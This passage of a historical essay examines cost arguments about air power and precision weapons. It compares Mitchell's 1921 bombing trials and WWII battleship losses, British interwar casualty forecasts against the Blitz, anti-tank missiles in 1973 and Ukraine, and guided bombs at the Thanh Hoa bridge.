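| 13 July | German destroyer *G-102* | Army bombers, 300-pound bombs | Sank in 19 minutes |
| 18 July | German cruiser *Frankfurt* | Army and Navy aircraft, bombs of up to 600 pounds | Sank |
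| 20–21 July | German battleship *Ostfriesland* | Army, Navy and Marine aircraft, bombs of up to 2,000 pounds | Sank |

The *Iowa* was the only battleship in the series that moved, and the only one the airmen had to find. An Army airship took two hours to locate it. Naval Gazing (2019), a naval history blog, puts its speed at 6 knots and reports that the airmen dropped 85 bombs and scored a handful of hits. By Correll's figures, 2.5 percent of the bombs hit the ship, which was moving slowly and was not firing back. Mitchell had declined to send his bombers to this trial, saying that an attack without live bombs was meaningless.

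The *Ostfriesland* had survived a mine on its way home from the battle of Jutland in 1916, and naval officers at the trials bet heavily that it would stay afloat. On the first day, the aircraft dropped 52 bombs of 230 to 600 pounds, which wrecked some of the ship's topsides but did little to its fighting parts. On the second morning, Army crews attacked with bombs of about 1,000 pounds. Correll counts one direct hit before the inspectors halted the attack. Naval Gazing's *Billy Mitchell and the Ostfriesland Part 3* (2019) counts three and says the Army crews ignored signals to stop.

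The Army attacked next with 2,000-pound bombs. Johnson had told it to bring three, but Mitchell sent eight bombers with one each, and seven arrived. He had ordered the crews to aim for the water beside the hull, where an explosion works like a mine. The first bomb fell at 12:18, the ship sank at 12:40, and the seventh aircraft dropped its bomb into the foam.

The trial gave real evidence about the last of the four chances in the formula for cost per effect, the chance of destruction, and the result went against the Navy's expectations. It also showed that existing aircraft could carry a heavy enough bomb 75 miles out to sea. It gave almost no evidence about the other three chances. The target lay at anchor in a known position, with no fighters overhead or guns firing, so the crews could take their time and fly low.

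Even the estimated chance of destruction was too high. Sailors from a tug had gone aboard hunting for souvenirs and left most of the watertight doors open. Some valves had failed during the tow, a seam had split in a boiler room, and there was no crew to pump out water or patch leaks. By the second morning the stern was so low that the ship was probably sinking already. Naval Gazing judges that a competent crew could have contained the first day's flooding and probably survived the next attack. That seems right for the smaller bombs, but it is less certain that a crew could have coped with the 2,000-pound bombs bursting alongside. Johnson and Mitchell had agreed beforehand that near misses would do more harm than hits.

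The best test came a few years later and got much less publicity. Under the Washington naval treaty of 1922, the United States had to scrap the *Washington*, an unfinished battleship of the latest design. The Navy set off three 1,000-pound charges and two 400-pound charges against it to simulate near misses and torpedoes. The ship stayed afloat for three days in heavy seas with nobody aboard to control the damage. Its armoured deck stopped a 1,444-pound bomb, and the battleship *Texas* had to sink the ship with gunfire.

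Johnson also mentions an experiment that deserved more notice. Soon after the *Ostfriesland* sank, a Navy squadron used torpedoes with practice heads to attack four battleships steaming at 17 knots, and "made a fine score". Of all the trials, this one most closely resembled how aircraft sank battleships twenty years later.

### The Navy's reply

In August 1921 the Joint Army and Navy Board, which advised both services, reported that the aeroplane had added to the dangers facing battleships but "has not made the battleship obsolete". General Pershing, the Army's chief of staff, signed the report. Mitchell's report, which contradicted it, soon reached the newspapers.

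The fullest reply, a 1925 article in *Proceedings*, the journal of the U.S. Naval Institute, argued that control of the sea meant control of whole oceans, and that no bomber could reach a fleet that stayed out of range of the enemy's airfields. Aircraft would therefore need carriers, which were "neither cheap nor can they be built overnight". Bad weather would ground the planes for weeks at a time. The defending fleet could fill its decks with fighters, which would always be faster than bombers and take up about half the space. A bomber that got through would have one shot, with no chance to correct its aim as a gunner does.

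Air enthusiasts also found it hard to answer the article's point that German aircraft had been within easy reach of the English Channel for four years while the British carried some 20 million people across it. Germany had more than fifty airships, which could lift more bombs and travel farther than any aeroplane of 1925, but they had done no damage to a battleship.

A year later, another defender of the battleship wrote in the same U.S. Naval Institute journal that an aircraft able to take off from a ship could carry about 500 pounds of bombs, too little to disable a battleship. Heavy bombers from shore could in theory reach about 300 miles, but a ship might move 70 miles while they flew out, so they would have to find it again. Newer battleships also had bulges, outer compartments along the hull that absorb an explosion, and torpedoes had not sunk any ship with bulges during the war.

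Some officers dismissed bombers more firmly than the evidence allowed. Rear Admiral Jones told a House committee in 1925 that he did not believe a bomb landing within 50 feet of a ship would do any damage, according to *Aircraft in War*, a cable report in a New Zealand newspaper. Such bombs had already sunk the *Ostfriesland*. A Navy board, whose findings Time summarised, made the sounder objection that bombers flying high enough to be reasonably safe from guns would rarely hit a ship. But the board was too confident about the guns. It relied on gunners having hit cloth targets towed at 4,500 feet in three-quarters of trials. That was an easy test, like the one Mitchell had set for his bombers.

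### Hitting a ship that moves

Between the wars the US Navy paid for a new bombsight, the Norden, to solve the problem of aiming from high altitude in level flight. According to Naval Gazing's *Air Attack on Ships Part 1* (2024), three aircraft bombing from 10,000 feet were expected to have a 41 percent chance of hitting a battleship at least once, and nine aircraft an 84 percent chance. If each aircraft's chance was independent of the others', those figures imply that about one in six would hit.

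Wartime results depended mostly on whether the ship was moving and how low the aircraft flew.

| Attack | Target | Dropped | Hits | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-war US Navy estimate, level, 10,000 feet | A battleship | – | – | about 17% per aircraft |
| Pearl Harbor, December 1941, level | Moored battleships | 49 bombs | about 10 | about 20% |
| *Prince of Wales* and *Repulse*, December 1941, level | Moving at speed | Bombs from 34 aircraft | 2 | about 6% per aircraft |
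| Midway, June 1942, B-17s, level | Moving at speed | about 300 bombs | 0 | 0% |
| Bismarck Sea, March 1943, heavy bombers, medium height | Convoy under way | 253 bombs | 19 | 7.5% |
| Bismarck Sea, medium bombers, masthead height | Convoy under way | 137 bombs | 48 | 35% |

The bombing results at Pearl Harbor matched the pre-war estimate almost exactly, because the ships there were stationary, as the *Ostfriesland* had been. About ten bombs hit, and one of them blew up the *Arizona*. At Midway, B-17s flew about fifty sorties against the Japanese fleet, mostly from around 20,000 feet. The pre-war estimate implied eight or nine hits, and the crews claimed over twenty, but Japanese records show none. A bomb takes more than half a minute to fall from that height, which gives a captain who sees it released time to turn his ship. The bombsight also needed about 45 seconds of steady flight before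 release, which made the bombers easy targets for gunners.

Crews probably overcounted their hits in the Bismarck Sea too, so the true hit rate from medium height may have been lower. But the difference between medium and masthead height is too big to explain that way. At masthead height the aircraft flew in at 50 feet or less and skipped their bombs off the water into the ship's side. They helped sink all eight transports and four of the eight destroyers. The method suited thin-sided ships with few guns, but a battleship's armoured belt would have stopped the bombs.

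Two other methods, dive bombing and torpedo attack, worked against warships at sea. A dive bomber descends steeply and releases its bomb at a few thousand feet or less, which leaves the ship little time to turn. Dive bombers from American carriers destroyed four Japanese carriers at Midway on the same day that the B-17s missed them. Battleships had thicker decks, and aircraft sank them mostly with torpedoes.

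Mitchell had underrated the aerial torpedo. His 1921 book dismissed existing torpedoes as nearly useless from the air because crews had to fly within 20 or 30 feet of the water to drop them. He also thought the weight of explosive mattered most, which favoured bombs. His description of the torpedoes of the time was fairly accurate, and he did ask for a live trial. Johnson believed such a trial might have exposed the faults that crippled American torpedoes early in the Pacific war. Johnson's text contains an inserted note disputing this, on the grounds that the later warheads were entirely different.

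### What sank the battleships

Fourteen battleships and battle cruisers sank during the Second World War, excluding those lost in harbour and those built before the *Dreadnought* of 1906.

| Cause | Ships |
|---|---|
| Aircraft alone (5) | *Prince of Wales*, *Repulse*, *Roma*, *Musashi*, *Yamato* |
| Gunfire or torpedoes from surface ships (5) | *Hood*, *Kirishima*, *Scharnhorst*, *Fusō*, *Yamashiro* |
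| Submarines (2) | *Barham*, *Kongō* |
| Aircraft and surface ships together (2) | *Bismarck*, *Hiei* |

Aircraft alone sank about a third of the battleships lost in the war and helped sink half in all. A torpedo from a slow biplane jammed the *Bismarck*'s rudder, and British battleships caught up with it the next morning. Cruisers and destroyers crippled the *Hiei* at night, and aircraft then attacked it until its crew abandoned it. Over the whole war, surface ships did as well as aircraft against battleships, which is better than Mitchell would have predicted.

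Aircraft had a large advantage over battleships in harbour. British torpedo bombers put three Italian battleships out of action at Taranto in November 1940. At Pearl Harbor, Japanese aircraft sank four battleships and drove a fifth aground, though three of the five later fought again. British heavy bombers sank the *Tirpitz* in a Norwegian fjord in 1944 with bombs six times as heavy as Mitchell's, and American carrier aircraft sank three more Japanese battleships around Kure in July 1945. Torpedo boats had also done best against ships at anchor.

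Aircraft alone did not sink a battleship at sea in wartime until 10 December 1941, twenty years after the *Ostfriesland*. That day Japan sent 85 bombers from airfields in Indochina against the *Prince of Wales* and the *Repulse*, which had no fighters over them. Thirty-four aircraft carried bombs and 51 carried torpedoes. Two bombs hit and did limited damage. At least eight torpedoes hit, and both ships sank. Japan lost three aircraft.

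This attack fit Mitchell's argument about as well as anything in the war. Japan used 85 aircraft to sink two ships, about 43 for each, and nearly all the aircraft returned. Even if Japan had lost all 85, they would have cost about 15 percent of one battleship at the 1921 book's prices. The 1925 writer had said that an aeroplane could not sink a battleship because it could not carry enough fuel, but these flew some 400 miles to do it.

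The Japanese battleships *Musashi* and *Yamato* had far more anti-aircraft guns, and sinking them took many more aircraft. In October 1944 American carriers sent about 260 aircraft against the *Musashi* and the fleet around it, and lost 18. In April 1945 they sent about 390 against the *Yamato* and its escorts, and lost 10. Some of these aircraft attacked other ships, so the number per battleship was lower. Even 390 is below Mitchell's 560, and well below a thousand. Sinking the *Roma* took the fewest aircraft. In September 1943 fewer than thirty German bombers attacked the Italian fleet with radio-guided bombs, two of which sank the battleship.

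### The carrier in the bill

Aircraft had to reach the ships, and most of the Pacific was out of range of any airfield. Mitchell knew this, and had asked for two carriers with 900-foot decks in April 1919, according to a later history from the U.S. Naval Institute. His 1921 book called for twenty. He wanted each to be about 1,000 feet long, make 40 knots and hold 100 fighters, with other carriers for the bombers, and he wrote that a carrier cost "far less" than a battleship.

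As a rough estimate, if a carrier cost half as much as Mitchell's $45 million battleship and held 100 aircraft in his proportions, 20 of them would be bombers. At $80,000 per aircraft, which is more than the fighters would cost, the ship and its aircraft would come to about $30 million, or $1.5 million for each bomber at sea. The price of one battleship would then buy about 30 bombers rather than 560.

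The estimate of half was optimistic. The Navy converted its first two large carriers, the *Lexington* and *Saratoga*, from battle cruisers that it would otherwise have had to scrap under the treaty, and each cost more than $40 million by the time it entered service in 1927. The large carriers of the next war cost around $70 million each, not counting aircraft or escorts. Seven of them were among the carriers that attacked the *Yamato*, and their hulls together cost about half a billion dollars, as much as five Iowa-class battleships.

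It would be wrong to charge the whole cost of the carrier force to sinking the *Yamato*, since the same ships had fought across the Pacific and would go on fighting. For an American admiral in April 1945, the carriers were a sunk cost, in Schuh's sense, and the attack itself lost ten aircraft and twelve men. A government deciding in 1921 whether to stop building battleships did not already have such carriers and would have had to pay for them, along with fighters, escorts and years of practice.

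Carriers turned out to be worth the money. A carrier could strike targets 200 miles away or more, compared with about 20 miles for a battleship's guns, and could also attack airfields and find submarines. The Navy's defenders had correctly predicted that carriers would be expensive, but had wrongly thought of them as merely raiders. The 1925 article expressed skepticism that three Japanese carriers could make eighteen American battleships obsolete. Japan used six to attack Pearl Harbor, and some of their aircraft carried a single bomb of about 1,750 pounds, more than three times the limit the 1926 writer had given for ship-based aircraft.

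Mitchell's cost argument was therefore about right on unit cost but badly wrong on two other terms. At Midway, the chance of hitting a moving ship from high-level flight was close to zero, whereas pre-war planners had expected about one in six. Bringing a bomber within reach of its target cost perhaps twenty times the price of the bomber. Bombers still displaced battleships, because a battleship was worth so much and most of the aircraft came back. But the low hit rate and the extra spending determined when this happened and who could afford it.

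In 1921 Mitchell wrote as though the warship was already finished. The United States stopped building battleships for 17 years from 1922, but it did so because of the treaty, and it started again before the war. Mitchell had also wanted a single air service, on the British model, to take over the work at sea. Britain had merged its naval aviators into the Royal Air Force in 1918, and its fleet's air arm fell behind those of the United States and Japan. Johnson blames the merger. As a naval officer he was not a neutral judge, but the gap was real. Only the British, American and Japanese navies fought the war with carriers in any number. Germany and Italy each began to build one but never finished it.

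## Bombers against cities, 1921 to 1945

A city is far easier to hit than a ship because it is large and cannot move. Most of the problems that spoiled Mitchell's estimate did not apply to bombing cities, so the main question was how much harm a ton of bombs would do. Giulio Douhet had been thinking about this since at least December 1914, when, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, he asked Italy for 500 bombers that could drop 125 tons a day. Douhet (1921) set out the full calculation in *The Command of the Air*.

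### Douhet's arithmetic

Douhet assumed that 100 kilograms of explosive, incendiary material or poison gas would destroy everything within 25 metres. A circle 500 metres across has a hundred times that area, so destroying it would take a hundred such charges, or 10 tons. The metal casings would weigh another 10 tons. Existing aircraft could carry two tons each, so ten could destroy the circle in one flight. A force of 1,000 bombers, half of them flying each day, could destroy fifty such circles daily.

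In 1921 Douhet estimated that a bomber cost a million lire, so a thousand would cost a billion, "about the cost of a single dreadnought". He said the thousand bombers could drop 2,000 tons in one flight, slightly more than Britain's 30 battleships could fire in ten broadsides. Mitchell told Congress the same year that a thousand bombers could be built for about the price of one battleship.

Douhet thought no defence was possible. If an attacker could choose among twenty targets, a defender who did not know which one was next would need a full-sized force at each, and so twenty times as many aircraft. He compared anti-aircraft gunners to a man chasing a homing pigeon on a bicycle. He concluded that a country should accept the damage it suffered and inflict more. He expected the enemy's civilians to rise up and demand peace after a few days, before their army and navy had time to mobilise.

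The promise of a short war was appealing after 1918. Mets (1998) writes in *The Air Campaign* that any military idea that seemed to make wars shorter or more economical was bound to attract support in the United States, where taxpayers also wanted cheap defence.

The calculation has a flaw that is apparent without wartime evidence. A hundred charges cover the circle only if they land in a perfectly even pattern. If they fall at random inside it, they miss about 37 percent of the area, because many land on ground already destroyed. A second load of 20 tons would destroy another 23 percent of the circle, and a third load only 9 percent more.

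Douhet's own evidence was also poor. Austro-Hungarian aircraft dropped about 75 tons on the Italian town of Treviso in 32 raids between 1916 and 1918. By his rule, 80 tons was enough to destroy a town of that size. The raids killed 30 civilians and wounded 50, or about one casualty per ton. Douhet argued that the raids were so small and so far apart that people had time to put out the fires and leave, and that the same tonnage in a single day would have killed nearly everyone. He may have been right that concentration mattered, but nobody had yet tried such a concentrated attack.

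### Fifty casualties per ton

British officials had somewhat better data. *Problems of Social Policy* (Titmuss, 1950), the official history of Britain's wartime social services, traces their planning figure for casualties per ton of bombs to sixteen German night raids on London in 1917 and 1918. The raids killed 270 people and injured 818. The Air Staff, the RAF's planning headquarters, estimated that the Germans had dropped 21 tons, which gives 52 casualties per ton. In 1924 the Air Staff rounded this to 50 and assumed that a third of the casualties would die.

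Titmuss found several faults in this estimate. Another official history gave a higher tonnage, about 24.5 tons. The casualties included 130 people hit by British anti-aircraft shells and 28 hurt in a rush to a shelter. Two raids accounted for over 40 percent of all casualties, and a single bomb caused 123 when it hit a printing works that people were using as a shelter. Using the higher tonnage and leaving out the casualties from the shells and the rush gives about 38 casualties per ton.

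The choice of raids mattered more. Over the whole First World War, Germany dropped about 300 tons of bombs on Britain and caused 4,820 casualties, or 16 per ton. The Air Staff had good reason to use London's rate because it was planning for London, but the forecasts of the 1930s in effect assumed that every bomb would land somewhere as crowded as London.

Officials kept the estimate of 50 casualties per ton of bombs and applied it to ever larger tonnages. In 1922 Lord Balfour, who chaired the Committee of Imperial Defence, thought an enemy could drop 75 tons a day on London. The Air Staff's estimate of the heaviest daily attack rose to 150 tons in 1934 and 644 in 1937, with a possible 3,500 tons on the first day. By then most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the casualty figure came from. That year the committee assumed a sixty-day attack that would kill 600,000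 people and injure 1.2 million, which implies 36,000 tons at 50 casualties per ton. In *The expected holocaust* (Airminded, 2008), the historian Brett Holman combined the most pessimistic official assumptions and got 168,000 people killed or seriously wounded on the first day.

In March 1938, during the Spanish Civil War, 42 tons of bombs on Barcelona reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, so the Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department raised its multiplier to 72 casualties per ton. About six months after it began using that figure, the department received data on almost the whole war in Barcelona, which showed 17.2 casualties per ton from 730 tons of bombs. Titmuss could not establish whether anyone used these data.

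A government committee also had two rates for property damage. First World War raids had done £14,250 of damage per ton of bombs overall and £35,000 per ton in the last year of raids, and the committee chose £35,000. Officials used the higher of two available rates in all three cases. Each choice was defensible, because recent raids were a better guide to modern bombers and providing too few hospital beds does more harm than providing too many. But nobody seems to have calculated the combined effect of choosing the higher rate each time.

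### Planning for the forecast

The Ministry of Health calculated that it would need between 1 million and 2.8 million hospital beds. The Home Office estimated that coffins would require 20 million square feet of timber a month, and considered mass burials and burning bodies in lime instead. In April 1939 the government sent local authorities a million burial forms. When war began that September, hospitals sent home some 140,000 patients to make room for the expected casualties, who did not arrive for a year.

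Officials feared panic as much as injury. Up to 300,000 Londoners had sheltered in Underground stations on a single night in 1918, and the 1924 committee took this as a sign of fragile morale. In 1931 an evacuation committee, worried about a "disorderly general flight", suggested a police cordon around London. By 1938 the police were asking for 17,000 regular troops to control crowds at stations. Eminent psychiatrists advised that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. By the government's figures, that would mean 3 to 4 million mental casualties in six months.

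Private insurers stopped covering war damage in 1936, and the Cabinet decided the next year that it could not insure property either. The forecasts may also have made ministers more cautious towards Germany. Churchill later wrote that they had to imagine frightful slaughter in London if they quarrelled with Hitler. How much this affected their decisions at Munich is unclear, because Britain had other reasons to avoid war in 1938. *War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth, 2025) suggests that the same fear kept both sides from bombing each other's cities for the first months of the war.

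### What the bombs did in 1940 and 1941

Germany dropped more bombs on Britain in 1940 and 1941 than the sixty-day forecast had implied, but they killed far fewer people.

| | Forecast of 1937 | Great Britain, 1940 and 1941 |
|---|---|---|
| Tons of bombs | about 36,000 in 60 days | about 57,000 in two years |
| People killed | 600,000 | 43,685 |
| Killed per ton, whole country | about 17 | about 0.8 |
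| Killed per ton, large cities at night | about 17 | 4 to 5 |
| Casualties per ton, large cities at night | 50 | 15 to 20 |

The forecast of deaths per ton was about 22 times too high. About a factor of four came from a lower death rate in large cities than forecast. The remaining factor of five or six came mainly from bombs that fell on less crowded places or in open country. The tonnage in the table is an estimate based on the number of German flights and their probable loads. Titmuss notes that the tonnage the Germans claimed for seven heavy raids was 2.7 times the British estimate, and if the German figures were right, the forecast was even further off.

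The forecasts also overestimated the pace of the bombing. London received about 8,200 tons of bombs in those two years, an amount the Air Ministry had thought in 1939 might fall in twelve days. The committee's forecast implied 10,000 deaths a day, but the average was about 110 in the worst year, which ended in July 1941. Over the whole war, bombs, flying bombs and rockets killed 60,595 civilians in the United Kingdom, about a tenth of the number the committee had expected in two months.

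Planners had overestimated deaths, but they underestimated the damage to housing. Titmuss estimates that in the big cities a ton of high explosive destroyed ten houses, made 25 more temporarily uninhabitable and left 35 people permanently homeless. By June 1941 about 2.25 million people had lost their homes, at least for a time. The government had prepared to bury the dead but had not expected so many people to need shelter.

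### Why a ton of bombs killed fewer people than expected

Some of the error came from preparations for the raids. In the London region, each ton of bombs caused about three casualties where fewer than five people lived on an acre and about twenty where more than forty did. Shelters spread people out at night, and evacuation thinned the crowded districts. Children, many of whom had left the cities, were less than half as likely as women to need hospital treatment for raid injuries. A multiplier taken from 1917 could not allow for this, and Titmuss points out that it should have fallen within days of any heavy attack, as people left, died or went to hospitals elsewhere. Precautions cannot explain the whole gap, though, because the casualty rate in Barcelona had been almost the same.

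Defence proved possible, at least in daylight. Radar gave Britain enough warning to send fighters towards a raid, so it did not need a separate force at each target and Douhet's factor of twenty no longer applied. The radar operators sometimes misjudged the number of aircraft by 300 or 400 percent, but they could still direct the fighters. Losses pushed the Germans into bombing mostly at night. British bombers over Germany made the same change, and Harrison and Voth explain that the bombers could not find anything smaller than a town in the dark.

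Douhet's estimate that a thousand bombers would cost as much as one battleship also left out losses. For most of 1941 and 1942, the RAF dropped barely 50 tons of bombs for each bomber it lost. At that rate, Douhet's thousand bombers, dropping 1,000 tons a day, would all have been lost in fifty days, and replacing them would have cost another billion lire. In May 1942, the British sent just over a thousand aircraft, about the number Douhet proposed, to Cologne in one night. The raid killed about 470 people and drove some 45,000 from their homes.

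Factories recovered quickly. Electricity use in bombed British cities fell by 10 to 25 percent and was usually back to normal within ten days, though Coventry took six weeks. Germany's war production roughly tripled between early 1941 and the summer of 1944 under much heavier bombing. Its managers found substitutes for scarce parts and moved 4,100 factories in one year. The moves used more than 70 percent of available building materials.

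Morale held in Britain too. People needed persuading to leave and did not flee in mobs. A review of Titmuss's book in The Spectator (1950) notes that only 45 percent of the expected number joined the first official evacuation, and that psychiatrists' consulting rooms were deserted once the bombing started. There had been earlier signs of this: Jones (2015), in *Air-raid casualties in the First World War*, quotes a Londoner who wrote in October 1917 that she had got past being nervous. The 300,000 people in the Underground may have gone there because it was a sensible place to sleep.

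### Hamburg, Dresden, Tokyo and the atomic bombs

The forecasters were right that bombing could kill tens of thousands of people in one city within days. The figures below are approximate.

| Attack | Tons dropped | People killed | Killed per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hamburg, July–August 1943 | 9,000 | 37,000 | 4 |
| Dresden, February 1945 | 3,900 | 25,000 | 6 |
| Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | 1,700 | 80,000 to 100,000 | 50 to 60 |
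| Hiroshima, August 1945 | one atomic bomb | 70,000 to 140,000 | – |

Hamburg and Dresden suffered firestorms, in which many fires merge and draw in air. Deaths per ton were still close to those in British cities, and the Allies killed more people mainly by dropping far more bombs in a short time. Only in Tokyo did deaths per ton exceed the British forecast, in a raid where American bombers flew low at night and dropped incendiaries on close-packed wooden houses in a strong wind. Two later raids on Tokyo, in late May, dropped about four times the tonnage but killed roughly 4,000 people, because much of the city had already burned and many residents had left.

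Bombing killed around 600,000 European civilians over the whole war, according to Richard Overy's *The Bombers and the Bombed* (2014). British officials had forecast the same number of deaths in their own country in sixty days. The historian Andrew Knapp estimates that the Allies dropped 2.5 million tons of bombs on Europe, about seventy times the tonnage the forecast implied.

The Allies took years to build their bomber forces. In January 1940 the RAF had 438 bombers available, none with four engines. By January 1945 it had 1,617, and the Americans had more than 3,000 heavy bombers in Europe. The Allies dropped an average of about 7,000 tons of bombs on Germany per quarter until the spring of 1943, and about 225,000 per quarter from the spring of 1944. German civilians never forced their government to make peace. The bombers probably helped win the war most by drawing German fighters and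 guns away from the fronts, although Douhet had thought air defence was a waste of resources that should have no effect on the outcome.

Douhet had told Italians that a sufficient bomber force "would not require exceptional resources". Italy built hardly any four-engined bombers, and Germany never had a fleet of them. Only Britain and the United States, which were among the richest countries in the war, built enough to attack cities on the scale he described. The atomic bomb then let one aircraft do what Douhet had wanted from whole squadrons. The American project to build the bomb cost about $2 billion, and the program for the B-29 bomber that carried it cost about $3 billion more. Together they cost as much as fifty Iowa-class battleships.

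## Guided missiles against tanks, guided bombs against bridges

The bomber fleets of the Second World War had to be huge partly because so few of their bombs landed near the aiming point. A precision munition, which corrects its course towards the target after release, is much more likely to hit but costs much more per round. Wars in 1972 and 1973 gave armed forces their first good evidence of how such weapons performed, and people drew two arguments about cost from them. One was that a cheap guided missile had made the expensive tank obsolete, and the other was that guided bombs, though expensive, cost less per target destroyed than unguided ones.

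### The tank after October 1973

On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel. Egyptian infantry crossed the Suez Canal in small boats with shoulder-fired rockets and Saggers, Soviet missiles that an operator steered through a wire. Israel had beaten infantry with tanks alone in 1967 and tried to do it again. About half of its 293 tanks in Sinai were out of action within 36 hours, and on 8 October an armoured battalion charged into an ambush and lost nearly every tank. Peck (2016), in *Is the Mighty Tank an Obsolete Weapon or Killer on the Battlefield?*, recalls hundreds of burning Israeli tanks with guidance wires draped over them. The National Interest's *Tanks* restates the conclusion many people drew, that if one foot soldier could destroy an expensive tank and its trained crew, hordes of cheaply armed infantry would overwhelm any tank force.

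Anti-tank missiles really were much cheaper than tanks. In the mid-1970s an American TOW, a better wire-guided missile than the Sagger, cost roughly $3,000 to $4,000, and an M60 tank cost roughly $300,000 to $500,000, or about as much as a hundred missiles. Even if only one missile in twenty destroyed a tank, the missiles would have cost about a fifth as much as the tank.

But missiles did not destroy most of the tanks. In the CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975), analysts concluded that enemy tanks had hit 90 percent of the Arab tanks destroyed and at least 75 percent of the Israeli ones, though they warned that their information was incomplete. That leaves at most a quarter of Israel's losses for missiles, rockets, mines, artillery and aircraft combined. A historian quoted by Defense Media Network blames Saggers for most of the losses in Israel's first counterattacks. Both could be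 right, since the CIA's figures cover the whole war on two fronts and the historian is describing a few days.

The Sagger missile's weak point was its operator. The missile flew at about 120 metres a second, so the operator had to steer it steadily for some 25 seconds to hit a tank 3 kilometres away. Israeli units told one tank in each formation to watch for launches and warn the others. Firing at the launch point often distracted the operator enough to make the missile miss. From 8 October, many units waited for Arab tanks to attack and shot at them from long range, which kept the missile teams too far away to be effective. The older method of using infantry against missile teams and tanks against other tanks worked best. According to the CIA, these changes brought the threat under control within four or five days.

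The missile's price also excluded the defences supporting it. Tanks and missile vehicles fired from earth mounds on the Egyptian bank, artillery covered the crossing, and one of the densest air defence systems in the world kept Israeli aircraft away. When Egyptian armour attacked out of its bridgeheads on 14 October, it reportedly lost 200 tanks in a day.

Counting wrecks somewhat undervalues the missiles. The CIA analysts judged Arab air defences by how well they protected the troops below, and thought the defences had done well even though Israel lost aircraft at a lower rate than in 1967. By the same standard, much of the Saggers' value was that they led Israel to stop charging the bridgeheads.

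### What armies bought next

Armies then bought more missiles and better tanks. Missiles spread quickly among infantry, helicopters and light vehicles, which had no other good way to destroy a tank. American forces fired about 3,000 TOWs and 3,000 helicopter-launched Hellfires in the 1991 Gulf War.

Tanks mostly kept their guns instead of switching to missiles. *Six Decades of Guided Munitions and Battle Networks* (Watts, 2007) describes how the US Army gave up on the Shillelagh, a missile it had designed for tanks to fire. A depleted-uranium dart from the gun of an M1A1 tank covers 3 kilometres in about two seconds, so the target has no time to dodge. The dart was also a cheaper way to penetrate modern armour. In the late 1970s, the Soviet General Staff rated the American tank with the Shillelagh above every other American or Soviet tank.

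Designers also changed the armour. An anti-tank missile pierces steel with a thin, very fast jet of metal, and layers of ceramic and other materials break up the jet. Britain announced armour of this kind in 1976, and the American M1 entered service with it in 1980. Israel added tiles that explode outwards against the jet, and later a system that shoots at incoming missiles. This protection was expensive. StrategyPage (2002) put the price of an M1 at nearly $5 million. After allowing for a rough tripling of general prices since the mid-1970s, an M1 cost three to five times as much as an M60. Armies still used tanks, but missiles had helped to make them so expensive that fewer countries could afford large numbers of them.

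The CIA analysts thought that no large modern army would again send unsupported tanks against massed infantry. Russia did almost exactly that in February and March 2022, when columns with too few infantry drove towards Kyiv and Ukrainian soldiers attacked them with missiles, rockets and artillery. Commentators again said that tanks were obsolete. Rob Lee, an American analyst of the Russian military, argued in September 2022 that bad planning and missing infantry explained most of the losses, much as in 1973.

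The losses since then are harder to explain away. By early 2025 Oryx, a group that counts wrecks in photographs and video, had confirmed the loss of more than 3,500 Russian tanks, about as many as Russia had in active units when it invaded Ukraine. By then small drones had made it dangerous to bring a tank near the front in daylight, and crews on both sides often fired from several kilometres back, like artillery. Yet both armies still ask for tanks, and Poland agreed in 2025 to pay about $6.5 billion for 180 more South Korean tanks, including support. The US Army cancelled an M1 upgrade in 2023 because it wanted a lighter tank.

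The 1973 argument therefore predicted the missile's future well but the tank's badly. Armies of every size adopted the missile within a few years, and the estimate of its unit cost was about right. But the argument overestimated the chance of hitting, which fell sharply once the enemy shot at the operator. It also overlooked that an army that wants to take ground needs something protected that can move and shoot, and a cheap anti-tank missile does not meet that need.

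### The bridge at Thanh Hoa

Most of the supplies North Vietnam sent south from Hanoi crossed one railway and road bridge at Thanh Hoa. It was 540 feet long and 56 feet wide, and its two steel spans met on a massive concrete pier in the river. The Vietnam War Commemoration's *Attempts To Destroy The Thanh Hoa Bridge* records that 79 American aircraft attacked it on 3 April 1965 and failed to destroy it. By the time President Johnson halted the bombing there in 1968, the Air Force and Navy had flown about 870 sorties (flights by one aircraft) against the bridge and lost eleven aircraft without bringing down a span.

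Hollway, a writer on aviation history, quotes General John Vogt, who helped plan the campaign, saying that half the unguided bombs would miss the aiming point by more than 250 to 350 feet. If that distance was 300 feet and the misses followed the usual bell-shaped pattern, about one bomb in sixteen would have landed somewhere on the deck. Only one in 1,300 would have landed within ten feet of a chosen point, such as the end of a span. The bridge survived many hits because the bombs struck the wrong places.

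A laser-guided bomb steers towards a spot of laser light that an aircraft shines on the target. In the first combat trial, in 1968, more than half of the 76 bombs were direct hits. The next year the Air Force dropped 1,601 laser-guided bombs of the 2,000-pound type, and 61 percent were direct hits.

According to Watts, 14 F-4 fighters dropped 24 laser-guided bombs and 48 small unguided ones on the Thanh Hoa bridge on 13 May 1972, knocking one span off its abutment. Air University, the US Air Force's college, dates the strike to April, but cloud prevented the crews from using their lasers then. Trains could not cross the bridge for the rest of the year.

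To estimate the cost of the two efforts, suppose that a sortie cost $10,000 to fly, an aircraft cost $2.5 million to replace, and each aircraft before 1968 carried eight unguided bombs at $250 each. Suppose also that each guided bomb cost $27,000, a deliberately high price because it is what the Air Force paid for each of its first 50 development kits in 1967.

| | Unguided, 1965–68 | Laser-guided, 13 May 1972 |
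|---|---|---|
| Strike sorties | 870: $8.7 million | 14: $0.14 million |
| Bombs | about 7,000: $1.7 million | 72: $0.66 million |
| Aircraft lost | 11: $27.5 million | none included |
| Total | about $38 million | about $0.8 million |
| Spans dropped | 0 | 1 |

The unguided strikes cost $38 million without bringing down a span, so their cost per target has no upper limit. Nearly three-quarters of that money went on lost aircraft, so the guided bomb saved most by sending far fewer crews over the anti-aircraft guns. The table omits the escorts and jamming aircraft used in the 1972 strike. With four supporting sorties for every bomber and one lost F-4, that strike's cost would rise to about $3.9 million, still about a tenth of the unguided total.

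This was a favourable case for guided bombs. They weighed 2,000 and 3,000 pounds, more than most of the bombs that had failed, which explains some of the difference in results. North Vietnam soon had trucks crossing the bridge again, and further strikes followed until Navy aircraft broke it with television-guided bombs that October. But this was one of many successes. In 1972 the Air Force destroyed more than a hundred bridges in North Vietnam, mostly with laser-guided bombs.

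### The auditors' doubts

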